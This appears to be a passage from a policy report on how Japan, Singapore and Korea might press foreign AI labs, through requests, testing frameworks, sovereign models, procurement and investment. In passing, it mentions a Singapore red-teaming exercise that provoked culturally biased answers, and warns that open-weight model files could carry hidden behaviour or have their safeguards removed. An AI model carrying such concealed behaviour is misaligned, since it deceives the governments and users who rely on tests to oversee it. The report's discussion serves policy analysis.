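The changes also affected only what Sora produced. At the end of October, a Japanese trade association whose members include Studio Ghibli and Toei Animation went further and asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. Japanese copyright law generally lets developers train on published works without asking, so the government had weak grounds for making the same demand. Meeting it would also have cost OpenAI far more than filtering characters' names.

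Japan used a similar approach with Grok in January 2026. The Cabinet Office asked X to prevent sexual images of real people, and on 16 January Kimi Onoda, the minister then responsible for AI, said the government would consider every option if nothing improved. X had announced its new limits two days earlier, under pressure from several other governments, so again the Japanese request came when the company was already giving way.

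Neither case shows that a Japanese request can change the behavior of a lab that is not already under pressure. But asking carries little risk. Users lose no service, investors have little to fear, and a minister who gets no answer suffers only some embarrassment. Asking early also makes the company aware of Japan's particular concerns, such as anime, while it is deciding what to change. A country that only asks should expect the success of demands like these to depend on whether larger countries want the same thing.

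### Singapore's frameworks and orders

Singapore publishes methods for testing AI and mostly leaves companies to decide whether to use them. Its 2024 Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI proposes a basic set of safety tests and, eventually, a way to accredit testers. AI Verify, a testing framework with its own software, names specific technical attacks for developers to try, which few other governments' tools do. A 2026 starter kit explains how to test applications built on language models.

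Singapore's documents cover some of the most serious risks. Schwab and colleagues found six provisions that call for assessing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks before a model's release. Five are in EU instruments and the sixth is in AI Verify, but no lab has to do the AI Verify assessment or send Singapore the result. The only firm commitment they found in Singapore's documents is the government's promise, in its 2023 AI strategy, to test frontier models itself.

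Foreign labs have been willing to take part. In late 2024 Singapore's media and technology regulator ran an exercise in which testers from nine Asian countries tried to provoke culturally biased answers from four models, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Google and Microsoft helped found the organisation that maintains AI Verify. Labs benefit because testers who speak Malay or Tamil find faults that the labs' own staff would miss. Singapore's influence here rests on persuasion, since a lab that stayed away would have lost only useful information. Participation is also much easier to document than any resulting change to a model.

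Singapore's financial regulator has more leverage over labs, though its rules apply to banks and insurers and affect labs only indirectly. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines under which financial institutions would list their uses of AI, assess the risk of each and manage their dependence on outside suppliers. A bank that uses Claude or ChatGPT would need information from the lab to make these assessments. Because many international banks run their Asian business from Singapore, a lab that refuses to provide it could lose customers worth far more than Singapore's six million consumers.

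This route has a limit that Schwab and colleagues found in sectoral rules generally: the enforceable ones apply to systems already running inside a supervised firm. Only four provisions concern the developer's own model, three of them from Singapore's health authorities, and none of the four is enforceable. A bank can ask for test results, a contract clause or notice of a new version, and switch suppliers if the answer is poor, but it is unlikely to get a lab to retrain a model.

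Singapore has also issued binding orders to foreign technology companies when the demand was narrow. In November 2025 it used its Online Criminal Harms Act to order Apple and Google to stop accounts on their messaging services from posing as government agencies. The maximum fine for disobeying was S$1 million, more than thirty times Korea's maximum under the AI Basic Act. Both companies said they would comply, although Singapore has only about a ninth of Korea's population. The order did not concern AI models, but Google is also a frontier AI developer.

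Like Korea's privacy rule, the order set a deadline and required a small change that the companies could make for one country. It also carried a fine large enough to matter to them. Singapore has not publicly issued such an order on the training or release of a frontier model, which a lab would have much more reason to resist.

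## Domestic models as an alternative to foreign ones

Korea's fines and Singapore's orders have accompanied demands too small for any lab to leave a market over. A government that wants more has to consider what its people would do without the service. A domestic model gives them something to switch to, which reduces the loss to users when a lab refuses a demand and the state shuts it out (L in the earlier account of the bargain).

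Governments also build such models for other reasons. Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argues that industry needs AI suited to each field in cost, speed and security, which need not mean a huge frontier model (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Singapore wants models that handle Malay, Tamil and Thai well, and armed forces want systems that run on their own networks. A model that meets these needs may still not help a ministry in a dispute with OpenAI. To help, it must be good enough for the uses people would lose if OpenAI's models became unavailable, affordable for the state, and ready before the dispute begins.

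### What a fallback changes in the bargain

In the earlier example, ten million users would each lose $50 of value a year if a lab left, so L was $500 million. Suppose four-fifths of that value comes from everyday tasks such as translation and drafting, for which the domestic model is nine-tenths as good. The rest comes from demanding work such as running software agents, for which the domestic model is one-fifth as good. L then falls to $120 million, of which $80 million comes from the demanding work. Improving the domestic coding agent would therefore reduce L much more than further improving the domestic chatbot.

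Against a single lab, though, the domestic model adds nothing in this example, because users would lose only $50 million by switching to a rival American model nine-tenths as good. A domestic model matters when all the American labs' models become unavailable at once, which could happen if Washington gave every lab the kind of order it gave Anthropic in June 2026. Even then, it adds only the difference in value between it and the next best model people could still use, which may be a free Chinese one.

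A successful domestic model can also weaken the state's threat slightly, because it takes customers from the foreign lab. If the lab's yearly profit in the country falls from $200 million to $130 million, it will accept a demand that costs it $15 million only if it believes the chance of closure is at least 11.5%, up from 7.5%. This effect is small compared with the reduction in L, but it means that winning market share and gaining leverage are slightly different goals.

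### Korea's contest for a national model

Korea launched its national foundation model project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Performance is compared with models from the previous six months (이, 2026, *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*), so the target rises as foreign developers release better models.

The science ministry set the project up as an elimination contest and supplied the teams with Nvidia chips and data. It chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI, and dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. Naver had used image-processing weights from Alibaba's Qwen, which broke the project's rules on independence. The ministry then changed its rules to admit another team, and the place went to a startup, Motif Technologies.

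On 18 August the ministry also dropped Motif, leaving LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. Each remaining team gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips for the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first half. Renting that many for six months costs about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team, according to an official's estimate reported by 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. The ministry will pick two finalists in February 2027 and support them until the end of that year.

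The August evaluation gave 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' assessments. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and 15 from tests by a Korean government agency. Motif had the best index score of the four teams but the lowest total. It filed an objection that its 16-point lead over LG on the index had shrunk to about four points in the evaluation (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The lead would shrink by that much if the ministry simply counted each index point as a quarter of a point.

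The ministry replied that the project values practical use as well as performance and that the teams had agreed to the criteria. This is a reasonable defence for a country that wants a fallback. SK Telecom already runs services for millions of people, whereas Motif has about 30 developers. In an emergency, a slightly weaker model that a telecommunications company can offer nationwide within a week may be worth more than a stronger one that isn't connected to any services, but the gap between the Korean models was more than slight.

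### How far behind the Korean models are

The four Korean scores come from version 4.1.1 of the index, which combines nine tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and office work (서, 2026, *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위*). The score for Alibaba's small downloadable model comes from the same version (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). The two highest scores in the table come from Cross (2026), *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*, which does not name the version, so comparisons with them are approximate.

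| Model | Developer | Score | Share of Claude Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic, United States | 60 | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 57 | 95% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba, China | 52 | 87% |
| Motif 3 | Motif, Korea | 47 | 78% |
| Solar Open2 | Upstage, Korea | 37 | 62% |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, Korea | 35 | 58% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, Korea | 31 | 52% |

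Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranks Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, above Claude Fable 5 on version 4.1. At least on these figures, the model that reached Korea's 95% target was Chinese.

Motif's result is still impressive for the resources used. In *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"*, 서 (2026) reports the company's claim that it built a preview version in about five months with some 700 government-supplied chips. That version scored 44, level with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Some Koreans suspected the teams of tuning their models to the published tests, but Artificial Analysis told the ministry that it had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. Motif estimates that it is three to five months behind the leaders. That may be true on the index, but the estimate deserves some caution because it is the company's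 own.

The ministry's decision also harms Korea less than it might seem. Motif announced that it would publish the final version of its model, and models from eliminated teams can still qualify as domestic in other government programmes. If American services disappeared, the contest's rules would not prevent a Korean hospital from using Motif's model.

### A bigger project and a free chatbot

The government has since concluded that the contest is too small. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money in a separate frontier project starting in March 2027, taking equity so that the public can share any returns. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) breaks this down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. Participating companies must match the public investment. Parliament passed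 the 2027 budget on 2 December with 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent to build a top-tier model, according to *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"* (김, 2026).

Those chips could turn Korea from a deployer state into a country with a frontier developer. To reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, each of the 10,000 chips would have to sustain about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly a quarter of the rated maximum of the older chips on which Mistral trained Large 4. The first Korean company to reach that total would probably also be the first to have to submit to its own government the safety assessment that the AI Basic Act requires above that threshold.

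Passing the threshold would not make the model competitive with American ones. The second vice minister for science, Ryu Je-myung, told reporters in October that aiming for parity with American companies was unrealistic, but that public and private money might produce a model close to the best Chinese open ones. His ministry is replacing the 95% target with more specific goals. Judging by the figures above, the model Ryu described would be roughly as capable as those Korea can already download.

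Two Korean academics quoted in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) doubt that the country needs both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and agencies to drop the national foundation model as soon as a stronger domestic one exists. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the first project was also meant to produce a frontier model, and that next year's frontier will differ from today's. The government has not decided whether to set up a special company for the work. Bae told parliament that he had dropped a plan to hand the project to the contest's two finalists because giving each at least 10,000 chips would look like favouritism (서, 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*).

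A free national chatbot called "AI for All" will come sooner, though it had not launched as of 5 December. The ministry plans to open it on 15 December, and teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao are making final checks, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). The service will combine a general chatbot with agents that find public services and apply for them on a user's behalf. Bae does not expect the finished version until the end of 2027.

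He also told the cabinet that the service had reached 90% of the performance of foreign paid versions (송, 2026, *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*). This is hard to reconcile with the index, on which no Korean model scored even 80% as high as Claude Fable 5. The claim could be true of everyday questions, which are much easier than the index's tests and are what most people mainly ask.

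According to an official cited in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026), the 2027 budget proposal gave the chatbot 250 billion won, enough to rent about 2,000 B200 chips and serve ten million people a day. That is a modest cost of about $19 a year for each daily user. With that capacity, the service could take in a large share of ChatGPT's Korean users if OpenAI left, but not Samsung's programmers, whose agents use far more computing power than a chat does.

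The chatbot is also less domestic than advertised. The ministry's rules, set out in 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*, require operators to use Korean models for at least half of the service but let them use foreign models for functions that Korean ones do badly, such as difficult reasoning. If the operators rent those models from American labs, a general cut-off would disable the functions for which Korea has no replacement. The whole service would keep working if they instead ran downloaded models on Korean servers.

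### Singapore and Japan

Singapore took a much cheaper route. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of open-weight models. In December 2023 the government committed S$70 million (about US$52 million) to the wider effort that includes SEA-LION, while Korea's frontier project will get more than sixty times as much.

AI Singapore trained the first version from scratch, in sizes of three and seven billion parameters. It then began retraining foreign open-weight models on Southeast Asian text. The second version started from Meta's Llama 3, and the third from Google's Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The fourth, released in August 2025, started from Gemma 3, and in November 2025 AI Singapore added a variant built on Alibaba's Qwen3. None of these later models would count as sovereign by the standard Korea applied to Naver Cloud.

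The SEA-LION models work well for their purpose. AI Singapore reported that both the Gemma and Qwen variants of the fourth version ranked first at release among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a test of Southeast Asian languages that it runs itself. The Indonesian company GoTo used SEA-LION to develop its own Indonesian-language models. AI Singapore did not design SEA-LION to replace Claude or ChatGPT for a Singaporean bank's programmers, and a ranking among open models of that size is no evidence that it could.

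Singapore therefore has a limited kind of independence. Nobody else can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, and its engineers know how to adapt new base models, but the base model's developer decides how capable the next version can be. AI Singapore's move from an American base model to a Chinese one reduced its legal dependence but added a political dependence. Google reserves the right in its Gemma 3 licence to restrict uses that break its rules, while Alibaba published Qwen3 under a standard open-source licence with very few conditions.

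Japan seems to be investing in AI for robotics and factories instead. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen over five years on a domestic AI company backed by SoftBank and the AI firm Preferred Networks. That plan seems to have led to the Noetra venture. According to Brookings, the state's industrial research agency selected Noetra, and Sony, NEC and Honda also take part. Noetra's planned cluster is almost three times the size of the one Korea wants to buy.

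Noetra's models may make Japanese industry harder to replace, but they will not draft legal briefs or fix bank software if American labs withdraw. Japan also funds Japanese-language models for government work. Chatham House groups it with Singapore as states that hedge by buying from several foreign suppliers and building their own systems only where independence matters most.

### Models that anyone can download

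For a government that only wants a fallback, downloading a foreign open-weight model is far cheaper than training its own. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scored higher than all four Korean models, although it has only 27 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end chip. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much larger and better. Brookings accepts that such models weaken the commercial case for developing another general-purpose model, and advises middle powers not to duplicate them "for symbolic reasons".

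This limits how much a sovereign model strengthens a state's bargaining position. If Korean users could fall back on Kimi K3 at 57 points, a Korean model at 37 or 47 would reduce their loss further only where a Chinese model is unacceptable, or where the Korean one is better at something the index does not measure. The ministry rated SK Telecom's model highly for its Korean, for example. Brookings expects regulators, security services and insurers to reject Chinese systems at any price in power grids, hospitals or telecommunications, so a domestic model would add the most in those fields.

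Recent tests suggest that downloadable models are a less adequate fallback for demanding work than they had seemed. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index, which bases 60% of the score on private test sets or secret answers. The best American model scored 58, and the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The gap on the previous version had been only three points. Moonshot did not publish K3.1 Pro's weights until November, and no model that people could already download in October scored above 32.

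The difference was greatest in long scientific tasks. On a set of 70 such tasks, which an AI agent carries out on a computer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 63%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 34% and the best model available for download at the time 13%. On coding tasks, judged by whether a project's maintainer would accept the result, the top American model scored 46% and the best open one 28%. The Korean models' August scores come from the older index, so they may also overstate how well these models would do on such tasks.

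Relying on Chinese open-weight models also makes a country dependent on their developers. A developer cannot recall files already downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones. MiniMax's M3 was among the leading open models in July. Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4* lists its successor, released in December, as proprietary. MiniMax may still publish the weights later, as Moonshot did, but a country that relies on these releases cannot require it to. A fallback model that nobody updates might remain useful for a year or so while frontier models improve.

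The files could also contain hidden behaviour that testers would struggle to find, and using them may displease the US government. Chatham House warns that a state that combines American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all three suspicious.

Open-weight models support a state's threat to exclude a foreign lab better when the demand is about privacy or consumer rights than when it is about dangerous capabilities. Suppose Korea threatens to shut out an American lab because its model does too little to prevent cyberattacks, and Korean companies would then switch to an open-weight model whose safeguards any user can remove. L is low, but so is G, the state's gain from carrying out the threat. Korea would have replaced a model that has some protection with one that has less, and the lab can work this out as easily as the ministry can.

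### How much independence to buy

The most ambitious option is a frontier model built by allies, including Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Leicht put its cost at about $500 billion over four years, a figure he described to Reed as educated guesswork. The yearly cost would be about 0.4% of the allies' combined output, which supports his view that the idea is not absurd on paper. Korea's 4.7 trillion won, even after private investors match it, would cover about 1.4% of the $500 billion, and its 10,000 chips are about 0.3% of the three million that Leicht thinks the project needs.

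His argument for a domestic frontier model is that every cheaper strategy depends on an assumption that could fail. Relying on open-weight models assumes that somebody will keep publishing good ones, and relying on American services assumes that the US government will keep them available. If frontier AI becomes as important as its developers expect and either assumption fails, he argues, only a state with its own frontier model is safe.

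Leicht nevertheless thinks the project will probably not happen. He knows of no treasury that would borrow for a speculative venture with no clear customers. The project would also depend at first on the United States, the country it was meant to insure against. Besides Nvidia's chips, its engineers would need American coding agents, because the frontier labs now rely on such agents for much of their own development. An allied lab without them would fall further behind every month until it had built its own. Washington could therefore do the most damage in the early years, before the allies gained any leverage from the project.

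Liu (2026) calls total self-reliance in AI an illusion in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, an essay for the Bennett School at Cambridge. The supply chain runs from energy and minerals to chips, data and talent, and no country controls all of it. Liu adds that attempts at self-reliance can backfire by turning ordinary trade into a weapon. Her example is Japan's 2019 decision to restrict exports of chipmaking chemicals to Korea, after which Korea built up its own suppliers.

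That case supports a narrower conclusion than hers: a state can reduce one dangerous dependence without removing all of them. By developing substitutes for a few chemicals, Korea made a repeat of the threat less effective, though it did not become self-reliant in semiconductors. The harder part is choosing which dependence to reduce. A language model also stays useful for a much shorter time than a chemical does.

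Chatham House and Brookings both argue for partial domestic capacity. Chatham House recommends that states build real independence in defence, essential infrastructure and sensitive government services, and accept dependence elsewhere. It also recommends setting money aside and agreeing terms with alternative suppliers before a crisis. Brookings wants middle powers to be able to move their work between suppliers, and to keep open-weight models ready in case they lose access to proprietary ones.

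This cheaper approach seems a better way to gain leverage over a lab than Korea's attempt to approach the frontier alone. A ministry that wants incident reports from OpenAI only needs to be able to manage without OpenAI's models for some months, which doesn't require a model as good as OpenAI's. Tested copies of several models and software that can switch between them would largely make this possible. They would not help with demands so burdensome that the lab would rather leave for good, because the state would then have to rely on its second-best model permanently.

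Although the models themselves are free, partial capacity also needs spare computing power. If American cloud services stopped, companies across the country would all want the same chips at once. Brookings suggests stockpiling processors and developing domestic chips for running models, and Upstage already works with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI. For now, Korea's chatbot, its frontier project and Noetra all depend on Nvidia. A sovereign model therefore protects these countries much better if a lab leaves than if the American government also restricts chips.

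## Public contracts and corporate partnerships

A government is also a customer, and the prospect of losing its business may sway a lab that would ignore a small fine. Refusing to buy from a lab harms the public much less than closing the market to it would.

### What a buyer can demand

A state buying AI needs only a tender document to set terms, and these bind only the companies that want the business, whereas a regulator needs a statute and has to apply it to every company it covers. The state's threat to take its business elsewhere is also easy to believe, because a ministry that dislikes one lab's answer can sign with another.

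A ministry buying an AI service can run its own tests before accepting it. It can require logs of what officials asked and what the model answered, and insist that the supplier keep the data in the country and not use it for training. It can also require notice of model changes. Labs often replace the models on their servers, so a tax office that tested one version in March may be using another in June unless the contract requires the supplier to keep the old version available. If the supplier breaks these terms, the ministry can withhold payment or end the contract.

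In March 2025, a group supported by the European Commission published updated model clauses for European public buyers of AI. The clauses cover risk management, record-keeping and audits, among other things. Using them is voluntary, and a town council that buys a few hundred chatbot subscriptions will probably have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

These contract terms cover the service, not the model's training. A buyer can ask how a lab trained its model and turn the model down if the answer is poor, but by then the training is over. A very important customer may get its own version. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for American security agencies that refuse less often when handling classified material. The public version of Claude stayed the same, so a lab can make this kind of change for one customer without making it for others.

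A large contract doesn't guarantee that a lab will accept the buyer's terms. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million, about 4% of the company's revenue that year. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it refused. Anthropic still kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon applied the label. Few deployer states will offer a lab that much money, and none could add a threat from the lab's home government.

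The sums are more favourable for smaller demands. Suppose a government buys a model for 100,000 officials at $25 each a month. The lab would receive $30 million a year and, at the 42% margin estimated earlier for Anthropic in Korea, make a profit of $12.6 million. That would cover the $5 million demand in the earlier example, but not the $15 million it costs once other states copy it. At the same price and margin, a contract for all of Korea's roughly 1.2 million public employees would bring the lab about $150 million a year in profit, three-quarters of its profit from the entire market in the example.

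Ministries and local authorities usually place separate orders, often through a cloud company, and no single order matters much to the lab. Chatham House recommends that governments require their AI systems to work with several suppliers' models, so that no supplier can lock them in. This makes a government's threat to switch more believable, but splitting the work between three labs also gives each lab less to lose. A government could keep both the ability to switch and the bargaining power of a large buyer by negotiating one set of terms centrally and letting each agency choose among the labs that accept them.

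Trade law sets another limit. Korea, Japan, Singapore, the EU and the United States are all parties to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement. In the contracts it covers, governments may not favour domestic suppliers or write specifications that needlessly obstruct trade, with an exception for national security. Requiring logs from every bidder should easily comply with these rules, but requiring a Korean model might breach them.

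### What the three governments ask for

Korea has the most formal entry condition. Its public bodies can buy cloud services only from companies certified under its Cloud Security Assurance Program. According to Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Points to Platform Law as Korea's Trade Barrier* (2026), the public and financial markets require at least the intermediate level, which includes rules on where the company keeps data and staff. The American trade representative says this requirement discriminates against foreign firms. Microsoft, Google and Amazon obtained the lowest level between December 2024 and spring 2025, but that level covers only systems that hold no personal data.

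The certificate covers the servers, not the model running on them, so a cloud company could pass even if its model gives instructions for making a pathogen. But Korea already requires foreign suppliers to be certified, and adding a model test or a duty to announce new versions would be easier than building a new regime. The risk is that the trade dispute over the existing conditions would extend to the new safety condition.

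Korea also attaches conditions to subsidies. Nam (2026) reports in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* that the science ministry chose the three consortia for the free "AI for All" service from six applicants and gives them computing power equal to 512 Nvidia B200 chips. SK Telecom, which leads one of them, already has an assistant with more than ten million monthly users. According to Nam (2026) in *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle*, the company will drop the chatbot that runs on foreign models when it relaunches the assistant for the programme. The programme's preference for domestic models is probably a reason.

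Foreign labs thus lose a way to reach Korean users, but this gives Korea no leverage over them, because a condition can influence a lab's conduct only if the lab can meet it. The programme favours models for being Korean, so OpenAI cannot regain its place by running another safety test.

Japan's Digital Agency runs Gennai, an AI assistant for officials. It opened Gennai to its own staff in May 2025 with foreign models, including Claude. Within three months about 950 people, roughly 80% of the staff, had used it more than 65,000 times, or about once each per working day. In October 2025 the agency announced it would add OpenAI's technology. In December the government said it would extend Gennai to more than 100,000 officials during 2026 and invited Japanese developers to offer models for trial alongside the foreign ones.

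OpenAI announced that it would seek certification under ISMAP, Japan's security scheme for government cloud services. This is a modest success for Japan as a buyer, because no other country requires ISMAP and OpenAI would have had little reason to seek it except to sell to the Japanese government. Japanese guidelines from May 2025 also tell each ministry to appoint a chief AI officer, screen for risky uses and use checklists when writing tenders and contracts. The guidelines bind the ministries and apply to a lab only through the contracts it signs.

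Singapore's government negotiated terms early, in 2023, when it built an assistant called Pair that it planned to offer to up to 90,000 civil servants. Microsoft agreed that neither it nor OpenAI would see officials' confidential data. In August 2025 Google named three Singaporean agencies among the customers for a stricter arrangement, a version of its Gemini models that runs on servers with no connection to Google or the internet. Google cannot read the data on these servers or change the model without the customer noticing.

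The public terms in all three countries mostly concern data and security. A supplier can arrange both for a single customer, and governments care about them whatever their views on catastrophic risk. Prices are much harder to find, partly because the labs' models often come bundled with cloud services.

### Korail's booking system

Governments also control services that AI companies want to connect to, because AI agents are worth more if they can book a train or file a tax return. On 2 December 2026 Korail, South Korea's state railway, signed an agreement with the science ministry and the three "AI for All" consortia, as 이 (2026) reports in *KTX 두 자리 찾아줘"... 이제 ‘모두의 AI’서 승차권 예매한다*. The consortia's agents will be able to find, book and pay for tickets through an official software connection.

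Other agents will not have access to Korail's official booking connection. In November, Korail blocked Pickle, an agent from a Korean-founded startup in Silicon Valley that had attracted more than 400,000 monthly users within about 40 days. OpenAI's Dots cannot book tickets on Korea's high-speed trains either. Korail defends the difference in treatment in Nam (2026), *State-backed AI agents' access to rail booking raises fair competition concerns*. It objects to software that logs in with a customer's account and operates the website automatically, because this raises privacy concerns and could give the software's users an unfair advantage in getting scarce seats. It says the official connection meets its security standards and makes clear who is responsible for mistakes, and that the same principles apply to domestic and foreign services.

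The defence is partly reasonable, because an agent that checks for tickets every second would beat any human passenger to them. But a startup official quoted by Nam asks whether every developer has an equal chance to get the official connection, and so far only companies in a state programme have an agreement. Foreign companies could argue that this is a trade barrier.

Korail could answer that complaint, and gain some leverage, by publishing its conditions and connecting any agent that meets them. It might require logs of each booking, limits on the number of requests and a company in Korea that pays for errors. OpenAI would probably accept, since these conditions cost little and affect only Korean bookings. The ministry is considering connecting the consortia's agents to more public services, and developers would value combined access to tax, health and identity systems far more than access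 to train tickets.

Passengers can still book through Korail's own app, so the state loses little by keeping an AI agent out. But the conditions can govern only what an agent does inside the public system, because a lab would give up train bookings before it delayed a frontier model.

### SoftBank and OpenAI

Japan has a much larger connection to a frontier lab through SoftBank, a listed technology investor in Tokyo. In March 2025 SoftBank committed up to $40 billion to OpenAI and planned to pass $10 billion of that to other investors, according to its *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025). It owned about 11% of OpenAI by the end of 2025. In February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion in three equal payments, which would bring its total investment to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). It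 has since made all three payments. The total is more than eighteen times what the Korean government plans to spend on its own frontier project.

SoftBank's investment gives it little formal control over OpenAI. For its latest $30 billion, SoftBank receives preferred shares that convert to ordinary shares if OpenAI goes public, and its announcement mentions no board seat or veto. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. SoftBank may have unpublished contractual rights, but it cannot outvote the Foundation on the choice of directors.

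Microsoft's experience with OpenAI suggests how much influence a large investor can have without a board seat. Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, yet it learned of the decision only moments before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and he was back at OpenAI within five days. Microsoft's influence came more from its ability to employ OpenAI's staff and supply their computing power than from its investment.

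SoftBank did have leverage before it paid. The 2025 agreement let it cut its total investment to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure as a more conventional company by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. An investor can set conditions while the lab is still waiting for the money, and SoftBank used this condition to protect the value of its shares. It has now paid, and OpenAI can find other backers. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, describes a round of up to $30 billion led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the American fund Coatue.

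SoftBank, by contrast, cannot easily replace OpenAI. Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* reports that SoftBank valued its holding at $99.6 billion at the end of September, $45 billion more than it had paid by then. SoftBank has also taken a $10 billion loan under which a large fall in the value of OpenAI's shares can force it to put up more cash or repay early. OpenAI is to be the tenant of an SB Energy data centre in Ohio for twenty years. SoftBank arranged a $40 billion short-term loan to fund its latest investment in OpenAI (*Execution of Bridge Facility Agreement Primarily for the Follow-on Investments in OpenAI*, 2026). When technology shares fell on 20 November, SoftBank's dropped as much as 16.58% during the day, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Shares Tumble as AI Sell-Off Puts Focus on $64.6 Billion OpenAI* (2026).

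By Hirschman's reasoning, SoftBank is therefore the weaker partner, despite the size of its stake.

SoftBank may have more influence as a customer. SoftBank and OpenAI each own half of SB OAI Japan, which sells AI agents to companies. Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q3 2026 earnings summary* lists it as a $3 billion venture, but when SoftBank announced the plan in February 2025, $3 billion was the amount its group companies would spend on OpenAI's products each year. If they spend that much, their spending would be about eight times the estimated revenue from all ChatGPT subscriptions in Korea. But cutting that spending to win a dispute with OpenAI would reduce the value of SoftBank's own shares in the company.

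This influence belongs to SoftBank, a private company that owns its OpenAI shares itself, and not to the Japanese state. A ministry could put pressure on SoftBank, whose telecommunications business needs licences, but SoftBank would then have to persuade OpenAI. SoftBank would probably help with demands that make OpenAI's products easier to sell in Japan, such as keeping data in the country. It has strong reasons to resist a demand that would delay a new model or reduce OpenAI's revenue, and it is well placed to lobby the Japanese government against one.

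National ownership may therefore make Japan less willing to confront OpenAI, without giving it more power to do so. Korea has a similar but smaller tie through SK Telecom, which invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023.

The United Arab Emirates is a better test of state ownership, because its government controls the country's largest investment funds. Even so, $30 billion at the reported valuation buys only about 2.4% of OpenAI, and the UAE investors would share that stake with Coatue. Chatham House argues that Abu Dhabi has used its capital, energy and location to obtain access to advanced models and a place in the American data-centre network. It describes the UAE as a valued partner that depends on American technology. On this account, the UAE's money has improved its access to the labs' products but given it no visible influence over how they are developed.

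### Memoranda between labs and governments

Labs also sign agreements directly with governments. In May 2025, OpenAI started OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offered to help build data centres abroad, adapt ChatGPT to local languages and needs, and raise money for local startups. In return, partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI would coordinate the deals with the American government. Anthropic's agreements have focused more on research and model testing.

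| Agreement | What the lab offered | What the government offered | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and Anthropic, February 2025 | Expertise and work with the AI Security Institute | To explore using Claude in public services | None |
| Britain and OpenAI, July 2025 | Technical information for the institute; to explore investment | To look for uses in public services | None |
| Korea and OpenAI, October 2025 | Cooperation on public-sector AI, training and data centres | Cooperation on the same subjects | Probably none |
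| Japan's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, October 2025 | Cooperation on methods of evaluating models | Cooperation on the same subject | Probably none |
| California, Delaware and OpenAI, October 2025 | Twenty concessions | Not to oppose the restructuring | Backed by powers over charities |

Britain's memorandum with OpenAI is explicitly voluntary and leaves future purchasing decisions open. If OpenAI stopped sharing technical information, the government could complain or end the arrangement, but it could not sue. The loose wording suits both sides because OpenAI gets a public endorsement and early contact with a possible customer, while the ministry can announce a partnership without running a tender.

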